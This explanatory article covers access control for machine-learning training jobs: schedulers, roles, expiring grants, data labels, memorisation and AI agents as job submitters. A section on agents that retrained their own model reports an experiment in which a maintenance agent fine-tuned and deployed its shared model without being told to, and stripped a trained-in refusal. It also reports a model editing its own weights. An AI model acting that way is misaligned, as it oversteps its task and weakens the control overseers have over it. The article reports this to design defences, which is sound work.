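# Access control for machine-learning training jobs

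## What a training job asks for and why it needs permission

Access control for machine-learning training jobs determines who may train models on an organisation's shared computers, which data and how much hardware they may use, and where the results may go. A training job is a request to run training code on a cluster, which is a set of many machines with accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), storage and a network. Several users share the cluster, and software called a scheduler receives their jobs, queues them and assigns them to machines. Universities often use Slurm, which comes from scientific computing. Many companies use Kubernetes, a system for running internet services, with additional software for queueing jobs.

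Most of the concepts come from ordinary computer security, but training adds a complication. The model a job produces can contain pieces of its training data, so giving someone the model may also give them some of that data.

A fictional laboratory has 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. The language team has 512 of them, and the medical and product teams have 256 each. The laboratory holds three datasets. W is public web text. M consists of patient records, which the laboratory may use only for medical research. C consists of customer conversations, which it may use only to improve the product. Four submitters send jobs to the cluster: Ana, a medical researcher; Ben, an intern in the language team; an automated account that starts a fine-tuning job every night; and an AI agent that writes and submits jobs on Ana's behalf. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller,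 more specific dataset.

### How a job travels

Suppose Ana wants to fine-tune a language model on M. She writes a script, adds lines stating how many machines she needs and for how long, and submits it. In Slurm, according to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, a central controller receives the job and puts it in a partition, which is a group of machines with its own queue and its own rules on job size, running time and permitted users. The controller works through the queue in order of priority. When enough machines are free, it allocates them to Ana, and a small program on each machine starts her code. That program waits for work, executes it, returns a status and waits for more. SchedMD's *Overview* compares it to a remote shell, which is also what an intruder would most want.

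Slurm does not automatically copy datasets to the machines, so the files must already be on a local disk or on a file system that all the machines can reach. Ana's script opens M from a path on shared storage, reads it in batches and adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to another path. When the script ends, the machines return to the pool, but the checkpoint stays where the script saved it.

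*Design and Operation of Shared Machine Learning Clusters on Campus* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A tool on the user's own computer sends the job over an encrypted connection, and a service on the cluster translates it into a script for Slurm. The user can later download logs and outputs, or open a shell on the machine where a small job is running. The system manages more than 160 GPUs for more than 480 active users. They submit over 200 jobs in an average week, most heavily between ten at night and one in the morning, when few operators are around. No one will read every request before its job starts, so software has to make most of the decisions, based only on what each request states.

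### The five parts of a request

Permission depends on five parts of a request: the submitter, the code, the data, the compute and the output destination. For example, Ana might ask to run her fine-tuning script on M, starting from a general language model, using 64 GPUs for ten hours, and to save the checkpoints in the medical team's storage. Her job would use 640 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour.

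Schedulers record some parts of a training job's request much better than others. The sample job record in SchedMD's guide shows the user, group, partition, processor count, time limit, command and working directory, but has no field for a dataset. In the Hong Kong system's sample request, the user states the machines, GPUs, script and library versions; any dataset would appear only as an argument to the script. *TACC* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2021) had earlier made the input dataset part of the job's specification, so it is technically possible to ask users for it.

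On a cluster with default settings, operators can see who submitted a job and how much hardware it requests. They cannot reliably tell from the request whether the job reads M or where the weights will end up, which are the details that matter most to a laboratory with patient records. Even when the form has a box for the dataset, the entry is only the submitter's claim. The job runs under an account called the job identity, which may differ from the submitter's own account, and the code can open any file that the job identity can open.

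The starting model also counts as a data input. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one author's work brought out memorised text from books by unrelated authors. That text came from the model's earlier training, and the fine-tuning made it accessible. Ana's request therefore has two data inputs, M and whatever the general model was trained on before she got it.

### What permission to submit gives away

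Anyone who may submit a job can, in effect, run any code they like on the cluster's machines. The *Security* page for Ray, a framework that spreads a program across many computers, states that the software does not differentiate between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit hides an intruder's control of a machine, and an S3 bucket is a file store in Amazon's cloud). Ray also does not enforce access controls between developers on the same cluster. Anyone who can reach the network ports of its job service can run code there unless the operators put a control in front of it, and real clusters have accepted jobs from anyone. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered a built-in token check, which its developers present as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

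Reading a training script before it runs is of limited help, because the script typically imports large libraries and can fetch more code while running.

Permission to start jobs also brings other permissions with it. Administrators of a Kubernetes cluster divide it into namespaces, often one per team or project. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that a user who may create workloads in a namespace can thereby reach its storage volumes and its stored passwords and keys, and can run the workload under any of its service accounts (accounts for programs, not people). If Ben can start jobs in the namespace that contains the nightly account, he can start one that runs with that account's permissions, without an administrator ever deciding to give them to him.

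Hardware is the more obvious resource a training job consumes. A job that holds the medical team's 256 GPUs for one day uses 6,144 GPU-hours, whether or not it produces anything useful.

The trained model is an asset, and it may contain some of its training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned language models to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and measured how much of the training data the models reproduced. The models regenerated 3,192 instances of protected health information, the American legal term for health data that identify a patient. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive material, such as diagnoses and family relationships. Later training does not reliably remove such text. In another test, up to 87%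 of what models had memorised from medical documents remained after a further round of fine-tuning. Memorisation increased with the length of the text that the researchers fed in, so an attacker who starts with no part of a record would probably recover less, but even a smaller leak of patient records is a concern.

The effect also occurs outside hospital models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted book text from commercial models, even under a conservative test that counts a passage only if it is long and close enough to the original that memorisation is by far the most likely explanation. For access control, a checkpoint from a job on M is therefore best treated as a partial copy of M, subject to the same restrictions.

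Weights can also be worth stealing for their own sake. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes unreleased weights as core intellectual property and ranks them as the most important assets to protect on OpenAI's research clusters. More than one person must approve access to the storage that holds them.

### The basic concepts

Confidentiality fails when patient records, or weights that contain them, reach someone with no right to them. Integrity fails when somebody alters a dataset, script or checkpoint without authority, for example by planting documents in W to distort a model. Availability fails when the medical team needs its GPUs but someone else's jobs are occupying them. One badly chosen job can cause all three failures, since it reads data, writes files and occupies machines.

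Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may do what it asks. The Hong Kong cluster authenticates users with a cryptographic key from their registration, which shows, for example, that a request comes from the holder of Ana's key. The cluster still has to decide whether Ana may train on patient records, a step skipped by systems that let every authenticated user do everything. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the American standards institute NIST, describes access control as a relation between subjects, which are users or processes acting for them, and objects, such as files and devices. A running job is a subject in this sense, so it needs its own permissions even if the person who submitted it is trustworthy.

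Role-based access control grants permissions to roles and assigns roles to people. The laboratory might let the role "medical researcher" read M. Ana has the role, so she can read M, and if she moves to the product team she loses both the role and the access. Programs can hold roles too. A Kubernetes administrator can bind a role to a user, a group or a service account, and the nightly account would get its rights this way. Roles are easy to administer because nobody has to maintain a list of permissions for each person, but it is also easy to make a role too broad. NIST warns that a role with more access than its members need raises the risk to privacy and security.

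Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define attribute-based access control as deciding requests by checking attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment against a policy. A rule for M could allow training if the submitter is in the medical team, the stated purpose is medical research, and the output destination is open only to that team. The laboratory needs a rule roughly like this because the condition on M concerns the job's purpose, and Ana could hold the right role but still want patient records for a product demonstration.

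NIST's glossary defines *least privilege* as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. Ana's account can reach M, W, her own files and several team folders. Her fine-tuning job needs M, the starting model, the code and one folder to write to. If it runs under her full account, a bug or a malicious library in the script can reach everything she can. The duration of access matters too. OpenAI sets grants for sensitive resources to expire unless someone renews them.

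### The parties a policy has to handle

An outsider has no account and should have no access. Authentication and a closed network provide most of the protection, and failures tend to be simple, such as a job service that anyone on the internet can reach.

A malicious insider has a legitimate account. If Ben wanted to take a model with him when his internship ended, he would pass every identity check. The remaining defences are to limit what he can reach and to require a second person to approve some actions. NIST calls the second measure dual authorisation and recommends that organisations consider rotating the approvers, because two people who always approve together can collude.

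Careless users are probably a far more common problem. On many Slurm clusters, people submit jobs from a shared machine called the login node, and some run their training scripts on it by mistake or for a quick test. When a script uses up the machine's memory, nobody else can submit jobs. Xu and colleagues note that such incidents continue despite warnings from operators. They eliminated the login node, so users submit jobs from their own computers and cannot log in directly to the machine that receives them. Other policies could copy this approach because it prevents the mistake without relying on warnings.

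If someone steals Ana's account, the cluster treats the thief's requests as hers. Authentication can help if it requires something harder to steal than a password, or if monitoring detects an unusual login. After that, the damage depends on what the account is allowed to do. The nightly account is a particular concern because its credentials are stored on a machine, it runs when nobody is watching, and it has no human owner who would notice an unfamiliar job.

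The AI agent is the newest of the five and fits none of the other descriptions well. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines an agent, in a sense older than current AI, as a program acting on behalf of a person or organisation. That definition is about enough for a conventional program, but Ana's agent chooses its own steps. It may misread her instruction, pick a dataset she would not have picked, or follow a command that someone hid in a document it was reading. It can also submit fifty jobs in the time she takes to submit one. If it works under Ana's account, the records will attribute all fifty to her. A policy that gives the agent a separate identity can give it fewer rights than Ana has, and the records can then show which of them did what.

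### Why the parts need a joint decision

The simplest design separately checks whether a person may submit jobs, read the dataset and write to the folder, but this can allow unsafe combinations. Ana may train on M and save the result in the medical team's storage. She may also train on W and save the result in a folder that the whole laboratory can read. If she submits a job that reads M and saves to the open folder, it will pass every check because she is on every list. The laboratory should still refuse the job, because otherwise Ben could load a model that has memorised patient records.

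NIST treats this as a separate kind of control, called information flow enforcement, which governs where information may travel, while access enforcement governs who may use it. In one of its examples, a file labelled Top Secret may not flow to a destination labelled Secret. In another, a set of personal data carries a restriction against being combined with other types of dataset, which is close to what the laboratory would want for M and C. Ordinary file permissions do not solve the problem because they are usually discretionary, so a user who can read a file may pass its contents on. Under mandatory access control, the system prevents users from passing information to unauthorised people or places, and they cannot waive the rule.

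A joint check on each job can still miss a transfer split across two jobs. Ana trains on M and saves the checkpoint in the medical team's storage, which is allowed. A week later, her agent submits a job that copies "a model" from there to the open folder. The second request does not mention M, so it will pass the check unless the checkpoint carries a record of the data used to train it.

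## Deciding who may submit jobs

An access policy must settle which people and programs may start training jobs. *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist by the American research institute RAND for organisations that build AI systems, calls for role-based access control that restricts starting and modifying model training to authorised users, to reduce unauthorised access and malicious changes. This control appears as COP.ACA-2 in the part on computers that an organisation keeps on its own premises, and again with the same wording as HT.RBA-1 in the part on staff. The part on cloud computing has no such control, but a laboratory that rents its GPUs faces the same risks and should probably follow the staff version.

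The word "modifying" matters because if Ben cannot start a job on M but can edit Ana's queued job, he can change its output folder to one he can read. The right to edit, resume or extend a job therefore needs the same restrictions as the right to start one. RAND leaves each organisation to decide who counts as authorised, and that decision takes most of the effort.

### Listing the submitters

The scheduler's records are a better starting point than the staff list because they show which accounts submit jobs. Suppose 58 accounts submitted jobs at the laboratory in the past 90 days. Of these, 45 belong to current staff, nine to programs and four to people who have left. The leavers' accounts should lose access the day they are found. The programs' accounts need more thought because each program runs code that somebody can change.

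The nightly account, for example, fine-tunes the product team's model on C, using whatever version of the script is in the team's code repository. Anyone who can change that script can decide what the nightly job does without submitting a job, so the list of submitters has to include them. OpenAI similarly limits who may create or trigger the automated systems that build and test its research infrastructure, because those systems can reach passwords and keys. More than one person must also approve a change to the code before it goes into use.

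Some submitters may come from outside the organisation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several other organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. That is a reasonable public commitment but too vague for an access policy, because employees' access varies so much. An evaluator who tests a finished model needs to load and run it, but may have no reason to train anything.

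### Roles and the duties to keep apart

The laboratory can build its roles from four permissions. Submitting means starting or changing a job. Approving means agreeing to someone else's request. Administering means configuring the scheduler, the storage and the roles themselves. Reading results means opening checkpoints and logs. It needs its own permission because a checkpoint from a job on M may contain patient records. The table adds two people to the example: Carla, who leads the medical team, and Dmitri, who administers the cluster.

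| Role | Holder | Submit | Approve | Administer | Read results | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical researcher | Ana | Jobs on W or M | No | No | Medical team's | After 90 days unless renewed, or on leaving the team |
| Language intern | Ben | Jobs on W | No | No | Language team's | Last day of the internship |
| Nightly tuner | The nightly account | One approved job on C | No | No | Previous night's checkpoint | After 90 days unless its owner renews it |
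| Research agent | Ana's agent | Jobs that Ana may also submit, for the task she set | No | No | Those of its own jobs | End of the task, or after seven days |
| Team lead | Carla | Jobs on W or M | Other people's requests involving M | No | Medical team's | After a year unless renewed |
| Administrator | Dmitri | Test jobs on made-up data | No | Yes | No | After 90 days unless renewed |

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that nobody can complete it alone. Carla can both submit and approve jobs on M, so the software must block her from approving her own requests and send them to another team lead. That lead must also be free to refuse. Ben, an intern, is unlikely to turn down a senior colleague, even though he would satisfy a rule that requires only "another person". Ana's agent should not approve anything for Ana, since it does what she asks.

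Dmitri is harder to restrict because he controls the software that enforces the roles and could give himself Carla's. The "No" entries in his row hold only if something prevents this. One remedy is to keep the role assignments in a file, require two people to approve each change to it, and have an automated system overwrite the assignments on the cluster with the approved version. OpenAI describes this arrangement for its infrastructure settings, which an automated system enforces on every change, usually several times a day. If Dmitri gave himself a role by hand, the next run would remove it. He might still hold the role for a few hours, or be able to switch the system off, so the laboratory also needs a log that he cannot edit.

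Separation causes practical problems in small teams. If only Carla can approve work on M, every request stops when she goes on holiday, and sooner or later someone will ask for her password. Each sensitive dataset therefore needs at least two approvers.

The laboratory should also separate permission to train a model from permission to deploy it. A researcher who has both can change what every user of the model receives without anyone else checking the change.

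### Permissions that expire

Security teams use the term *standing access* for permissions that people hold even when they aren't using them. In June 2024 OpenAI described AccessManager, a service it had built to manage permissions on its research systems and keep them narrow. When a researcher requested a role, the service sent the request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Policies could be strict or flexible, and OpenAI used them to require several approvers for weight storage and to apply its expiry dates.

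People often get over-broad roles because they ask for the role they have heard of. AccessManager also addressed this problem by letting users search for a resource and having OpenAI's language model GPT-4 suggest more specific roles that gave access to it. People still checked the choice, both at the initial request and at any later approval step. OpenAI's description is good evidence of the design, but OpenAI called it a snapshot and did not publish how long grants lasted or how often approvers refused requests, so it is weak evidence of how well the design worked.

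Outsiders cannot easily tell whether laboratories have reduced standing access since then. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI. They used public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe a generic AI developer, and found no named person or team responsible for keeping access policy current, though someone inside each company may well do this. The analysis also describes how permission exceptions accumulate through everyday decisions that each seem sensible.

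Expiry helps with this because permissions lapse unless someone asks to renew them, so nobody has to remember to remove them. Shorter grants take more of the approvers' time, however. If the laboratory's 45 staff hold 120 sensitive grants between them, approvers handle about two renewals per working day when each grant lasts 90 days and about six when each lasts 30. At six a day, they may start approving requests without reading them, which would in effect give people standing access. Ninety days for M and a few days for one-off tasks seems a reasonable place to start.

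Some events should end access before the expiry date. When Ana moves to the product team, the change in her staff record should remove her medical role on the same day it adds her product role. Laboratories are more likely to forget to remove the old role than to add the new one, because Ana will complain if she cannot work but not if she has too much access. If she kept both roles, she could train on both M and C, which the laboratory wants to keep apart.

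An employee who leaves may still have jobs waiting in the queue, keys stored in scripts, and automated accounts or agents that act for them. Besides disabling their login, a leaving procedure has to cancel or reassign the jobs, revoke the keys, and find a new owner for each account or agent. This applies equally to temporary staff, who can also do serious damage while they are still employed. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with colleagues' model training.

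### Programs and AI agents as submitters

Role systems were developed for staff, who number in the dozens or thousands and join through a personnel office. Agents can be added much faster. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic counted about 30,000 AI agents (Ghaffary says over 30,000) doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. The count is the company's own and covers all kinds of work, so it does not show how many agents were submitting training jobs. At that scale, administrators cannot register and review every agent by hand. They have to review a small number of agent roles and let software issue a temporary identity from one of them each time an agent starts.

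*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) describes AI systems that do research inside laboratories as having insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. It warns that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of later AI systems. For access control, an agent is therefore more like a new, unvetted colleague than a tool on an employee's computer.

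The simplest way to let an agent submit jobs is to give it Ana's credentials, since existing software then works without changes. But the records then don't distinguish her jobs from the agent's, and the laboratory cannot block the agent without locking her out too. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, but if the record names only the agent, nobody can tell who wanted the job, and the cluster cannot check whether that person was allowed to run it.

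A better arrangement records both. The agent authenticates as itself and names its principal, the person for whom it is acting, and the cluster checks that the principal really did delegate the task. The agent should then hold no more than the overlap of its own rights and its principal's. With a limit for the task, the rule is:

rights of the job = rights of the agent ∩ rights of the principal ∩ rights the task needs

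The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". Suppose the laboratory offers the same agent software to all three teams, so the agent role covers W, M and C. The role allows writing to team storage but not to the open folder, which the whole laboratory can read. Ana may use W and M and may write to the open folder. When the agent works for her, it can use W and M but cannot write to the open folder. When it works for Ben, it can use only W.

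Each part of the rule prevents a different failure. If the cluster checked only the agent's rights, Ben could ask the agent to train on patient records and receive a model he isn't allowed to train himself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them. If the cluster checked only Ana's rights, a mistaken or manipulated agent could access everything she can. The task limit matters because Ana might have asked the agent only to fix a plotting script, which requires no training.

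The cluster should work out the overlap when the job starts, not when Ana sets up the agent, so that the agent loses M when she does. If the agent starts other agents, they should inherit its limits. The rule also assumes that each agent session serves one person. An agent that has just read C for a product engineer might repeat some of it to Ben, even though he cannot open the file, so a new principal should get a new session. (Tying the running job's own account to these rights is a matter of enforcement.)

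Each job also needs a person who is accountable for it. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* argues that firms cannot automate human accountability, and suggests financial regulation as a model because it has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. In the laboratory, Ana is accountable for the tasks she gives her agent, and the person who maintains the agent role is accountable for what that role permits. The nightly account needs a named owner in the product team and a deputy. If neither confirms the account at renewal, it expires.

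Naming an owner for a job does little good unless the owner can stop it. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, the public record lists a role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit has finished, but no role that would withdraw the model. Ana should be able to cancel all the jobs her agent has submitted with one command, and the operators on duty should be able to do the same if she is asleep.

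### Agents that retrained their own model

An experiment by the AI security company Irregular shows why an agent's access rights need to depend on its task. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download) served two roles in the same system. One copy powered an application that translated plain English into "kelp", a query language the researchers had made up. Another copy powered a coding agent assigned to maintain that application. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint.

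The application initially scored 0% on kelp queries set aside for testing. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries. They did not mention training, changing weights or replacing a model. The agent had the application's code, the weights, tools for testing and training, and a way to deploy a new model. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the model was Alibaba's Qwen and that the prompt told the agent it had full shell access, meaning it could run any command on the machine.

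The agent decided that the shared model was causing the wrong answers, so it fine-tuned the model and put the new version into service. This changed both the application and every later copy of the agent, since they all used the same model. Fine-tuning is an ordinary way to teach a model a new query language, but nobody had decided that a maintenance request should include permission to train, or that the new version was fit to replace the old one.

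The researchers also planted six made-up values in the fine-tuning data, including an API key (a password for programs), an email address and a home address. According to TechRadar, the updated model could reproduce those three without access to the original data. In another test, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions and asked it to fix the problem. The agent wrote code that contained the competitors' names and generated training examples in a loop, so it did not need the model to answer the forbidden questions. Training on those examples removed the refusal for every service that used the model.

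Irregular built the setting so that retraining was possible, so the results do not show how often agents would choose it in ordinary workplaces. The choice also depended heavily on conditions. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. More capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they completed the whole update less reliably. Because the available tools influenced the choice of method, an agent that maintains an application should not have permission to write to the weights when it can do its work without it, as is often the case.

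Blocking training tools would not be enough. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports on work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights directly, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The work covers one family of models, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Still, an agent that edits a file of weights may never submit a training job, so the scheduler would have nothing to check. RAND's control on modifying training should be paired with a rule on who may overwrite a model in use. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that an AI system makes for itself.

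### What human approval costs

Researchers often object that approvals slow them down, and in the simplest version of the system they are right. Suppose the laboratory receives 400 jobs a day and sends 5% of them to a person for review. At 15 minutes each, those 20 jobs would take five hours a day, which is most of one person's working time. The reviewer would also have to know enough about both medicine and machine learning to understand the requests.

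The delay is likely to annoy people more than the five hours spent on review. While a job waits for approval, the scheduler can give its GPUs to someone else, so the delay mainly affects the researcher. Many researchers submit jobs late at night, as on the Hong Kong cluster. If Ana submits one at eleven and the approver arrives at nine, her job waits ten hours for a 15-minute review. If agents raise the total to 4,000 jobs a day and the laboratory still reviews 5%, the reviewing itself takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people.

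Human reviewers also become less reliable when almost everything they see is fine. If one in a thousand reviewed jobs is dangerous, someone who reads 20 a day will see one about every 50 working days. Agents make review harder still because they submit their own explanation with their work. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe this problem in code review, where reviewers tend to accept the agent's account of what it was trying to do. The approval screen for training jobs should therefore start with facts drawn from the cluster's own records, such as the dataset, the starting model and the output folder, and show the agent's explanation below them.

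The best answer to the objection is to approve kinds of work instead of individual jobs. A pre-approved job template fixes the parts that create risk and lets the submitter change the rest. For Ana's regular work, the template could fix the script's exact version, M as the dataset, the starting model, a maximum of 64 GPUs and the medical team's storage as the destination. She could still change the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of data adjusts the weights. A job that matches the template starts without review, at any hour, whether Ana or her agent submits it. A job that changes a fixed part goes to Carla or her deputy for review.

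If templates cover 15 of the 20 jobs that would otherwise need review, the remaining five take 75 minutes a day. Reviewing ten templates for two hours each every three months adds about 20 minutes per working day, for a total of just over an hour and a half. The saving depends on the templates being narrow. Approving a template that lets the submitter pass any file path to the script means approving every dataset the job can open, and approving one that lets the script download code while running means approving whatever it downloads.

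Automated checks can reduce the human share much further. Mint reports that an online monitor at Anthropic examines every agent action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Another system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. An agent's decision is usually much smaller than a training job, so these rates do not transfer to the laboratory. A low blocking rate also does not show that the monitor caught what it should have.

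Checking after submission can suit some training jobs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents comes about 30 minutes after a session. A review that soon could still stop most of the computation in a ten-hour fine-tuning job that writes only to the medical team's storage. But a job that copies a checkpoint to another company's servers could finish in minutes, well before the review. Jobs that send results somewhere new or are likely to produce highly capable models should wait for approval.

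Some work will fit neither a template nor the approvers' working hours. OpenAI accepts that research sometimes needs exceptions, provided they come with compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards against the risk that the normal rule covers. If Ana needs to start an unusual job on M on a Saturday when neither approver is available, the laboratory could let it run but send the checkpoints to a locked folder that nobody, including Ana, can open until Carla has reviewed the job on Monday. This lets Ana train over the weekend while the patient records stay where they are. The exception should name an owner and the rule it replaces, and should end on Monday evening. If Ana asks for the same exception three Saturdays in a row, the laboratory probably needs a new template.

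## Deciding which data a job may use

An approver can judge a job on M only if the laboratory has already decided what people may do with M. Most storage systems have nowhere to record that decision. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out Slurm clusters, explains in its user guide how to set read, write and execute permissions on training data. For a shared dataset, it suggests a folder that every user can read and only administrators can change. That would suit W but not M, because these permissions cannot restrict access to a particular purpose.

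### Reading a dataset and training on it

If Ana trains a model on a patient's record that she is authorised to see, everyone who can use the model may be able to extract parts of that record. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Permissioned LLMs* that an organisation's access controls "can completely break down" if it fine-tunes a model on data from separate departments and then lets people with different rights query it. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe the same leak in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*.

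Permission to read data doesn't imply permission to train on it, or the reverse. Ben may read the questions that the laboratory uses to test its models, but he should never train on them, because that would make the test scores meaningless. A publisher's licence may let staff read an archive but forbid training on it. Conversely, Ana's job has to read all of M, but Ana may never need to open a record herself, so the laboratory could give access to the job and not to her account. Her script could still print records into its logs, so the logs would need the same protection as M.

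### What a data label holds

A data label is a machine-readable mark on a dataset or model that states its sensitivity and the purposes for which people may use it. It should also give the licence, an owner and an expiry date. The laboratory's labels might look like this:

| Field | W | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Public | Restricted; patients | Confidential; customers |
| Permitted purposes | General research, medical research, product improvement | Medical research | Product improvement |
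| Licence | Varies by website | Agreement with two hospitals | The product's terms of service |
| Owner | Head of the language team | Carla | Head of the product team |
| Expiry | Review after a year | End of the hospital agreement | 180 days after each conversation |

Sensitivity here consists of a level, which runs from public through confidential to restricted, and a category, which is the group of people the data describe. Someone who handles restricted patient data needs clearance for both that level and that category.

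The purposes have to come from a short fixed list, because software cannot reliably compare free text. The list also needs to record which purposes include others. If one hospital allows "cancer research" and another allows "medical research", software that only checks whether the phrases match will find no overlap, although a cancer project would satisfy both hospitals.

A licence field should record permission to train separately from permission to distribute the trained model, because the law is unsettled. *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, reports that in the two American cases decided by then, courts found that training can be fair use, within limits. A German court found that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, but that ruling was under appeal when the paper was published.

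An expiry date is ambiguous unless the label explains what happens when it passes. The end of the hospital agreement might only stop new training on M, or it might also require the laboratory to retire the models it has already trained. Carla should find out which before the first job runs. As the owner, she also has to agree to any change in the label. Data without a label should count as restricted, with no permitted purposes, until somebody labels it. Otherwise people could avoid the rules simply by leaving the label off.

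### Combining the labels

Most training jobs have more than one input, so the laboratory needs a rule for the label of the result. Each input has a sensitivity s and a set of permitted purposes P. For a job with n inputs, the rule is:

label of the output = (s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ … ∨ sₙ, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ)

The symbol ∨ stands for the least upper bound, the lowest sensitivity that is at least as strict as every input's. It has the highest level among the inputs and all of their categories, so a model trained on restricted patient data and confidential customer data is restricted and belongs to both the patient and customer categories. Adding inputs to a job can only shrink the set of purposes, because the laboratory may use the model only in ways that every input allows.

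| Inputs | Sensitivity of the output | Purposes left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and M | Restricted; patients | Medical research | Allow for medical research |
| W and C | Confidential; customers | Product improvement | Allow for product improvement |
| C and M | Restricted; patients and customers | None | Refuse |
| M and the nightly model | Restricted; patients and customers | None | Refuse |

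People are likely to miss the last row. The nightly model started from a model trained on W and was then trained on C. If Ana chose it as her starting model because it writes fluent dialogue, her request would list only one dataset, M, but the resulting model could also contain customer conversations. The starting model therefore counts as an input with its own label, and so does any text generated by a model. If Ana's medical model writes 50,000 fictional patient histories, they take that model's label because some may include details about real patients.

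Because a checkpoint from a job on M keeps M's restrictions, the same rule catches a transfer split across two jobs. (The label also limits where the first job may write.)

Purposes are harder to verify. The cluster can check that "medical research" is on the list for M, but it cannot determine whether Ana's project is medical research. A person has to judge that when reviewing her template or approving the job.

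### Military files and lattices

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the MITRE Corporation, described a formal model of security for US Air Force computers that held files of different classifications. Their model has two main rules. A process may not read data above its clearance, and it may not write to a place below the level of the data it is reading. The second rule protects against untrustworthy programs, even when the user is trustworthy. An officer cleared for secret files might run software that quietly copies them into an unclassified folder. Ana's script, with its imported libraries, poses the same problem.

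Dorothy Denning generalised the idea in 1976. In her model each piece of information has a security class, the classes form a lattice, and the result of an operation takes the least upper bound of its operands' classes. A lattice is an ordering in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The laboratory's labels form one if a label counts as stricter when it has a higher sensitivity, fewer purposes or both:

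(s₁, P₁) ≤ (s₂, P₂) exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂ and P₂ ⊆ P₁

The symbol ⊆ means that every purpose in P₂ is also in P₁. Under this ordering, the combination rule gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as every input's label. The result doesn't depend on the order of the inputs or the number of jobs, so training on W, then M, then C gives the same label as training on all three at once.

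The known drawback is label creep. Labels never become less strict by themselves, so a laboratory that keeps building on its own models will gradually restrict more of them, including some that contain very little sensitive material.

### How much data comes out again

Whether the rule is too strict depends on how much of its training data a model reproduces. *Extracting books from production language models* reports attempts to recover 13 books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short opening passage and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

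These models are old, and the researchers mostly chose books that another model had already memorised heavily, so the high figures don't apply to a typical document. But the models had safeguards against reproducing training data, which the researchers had to bypass on Claude and GPT-4.1. A checkpoint on the laboratory's own storage has no output filter unless somebody adds one.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) give a less alarming estimate in *FlexOlmo*. They sampled 10,000 documents from a mathematics dataset, gave a model the start of each and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation closely matched the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on the dataset, and 0.7% from their combined model, which had one component trained on it. To check the method, they also attacked a model trained for 100 passes over a small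 dataset, and extracted 60%. The rate for Ana's job probably falls between these results, since fine-tuning often makes several passes over a fairly small dataset.

A model that had never seen the mathematics data still scored 0.1%, because some openings have only one plausible continuation. Any such test needs a baseline in which the model has not seen the text, and a clean one is hard to find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a book published after the tested model's training data ended, but notes that new books can quote old ones.

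For patient records, giving a model the same access label as its training data seems the right default, as long as there is some way to lower the label later. The laboratory has to label the model before training, when nobody knows which records it will memorise. An extraction test afterwards gives only a lower bound on what can be recovered, because a better attack may recover more. The drawback is that this default can restrict useful models more than necessary, since a model that reproduces 0.7% of a dataset is not equivalent to the dataset.

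### Lowering a label

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result, offers the most rigorous case for a lower label. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models. Training is differentially private if:

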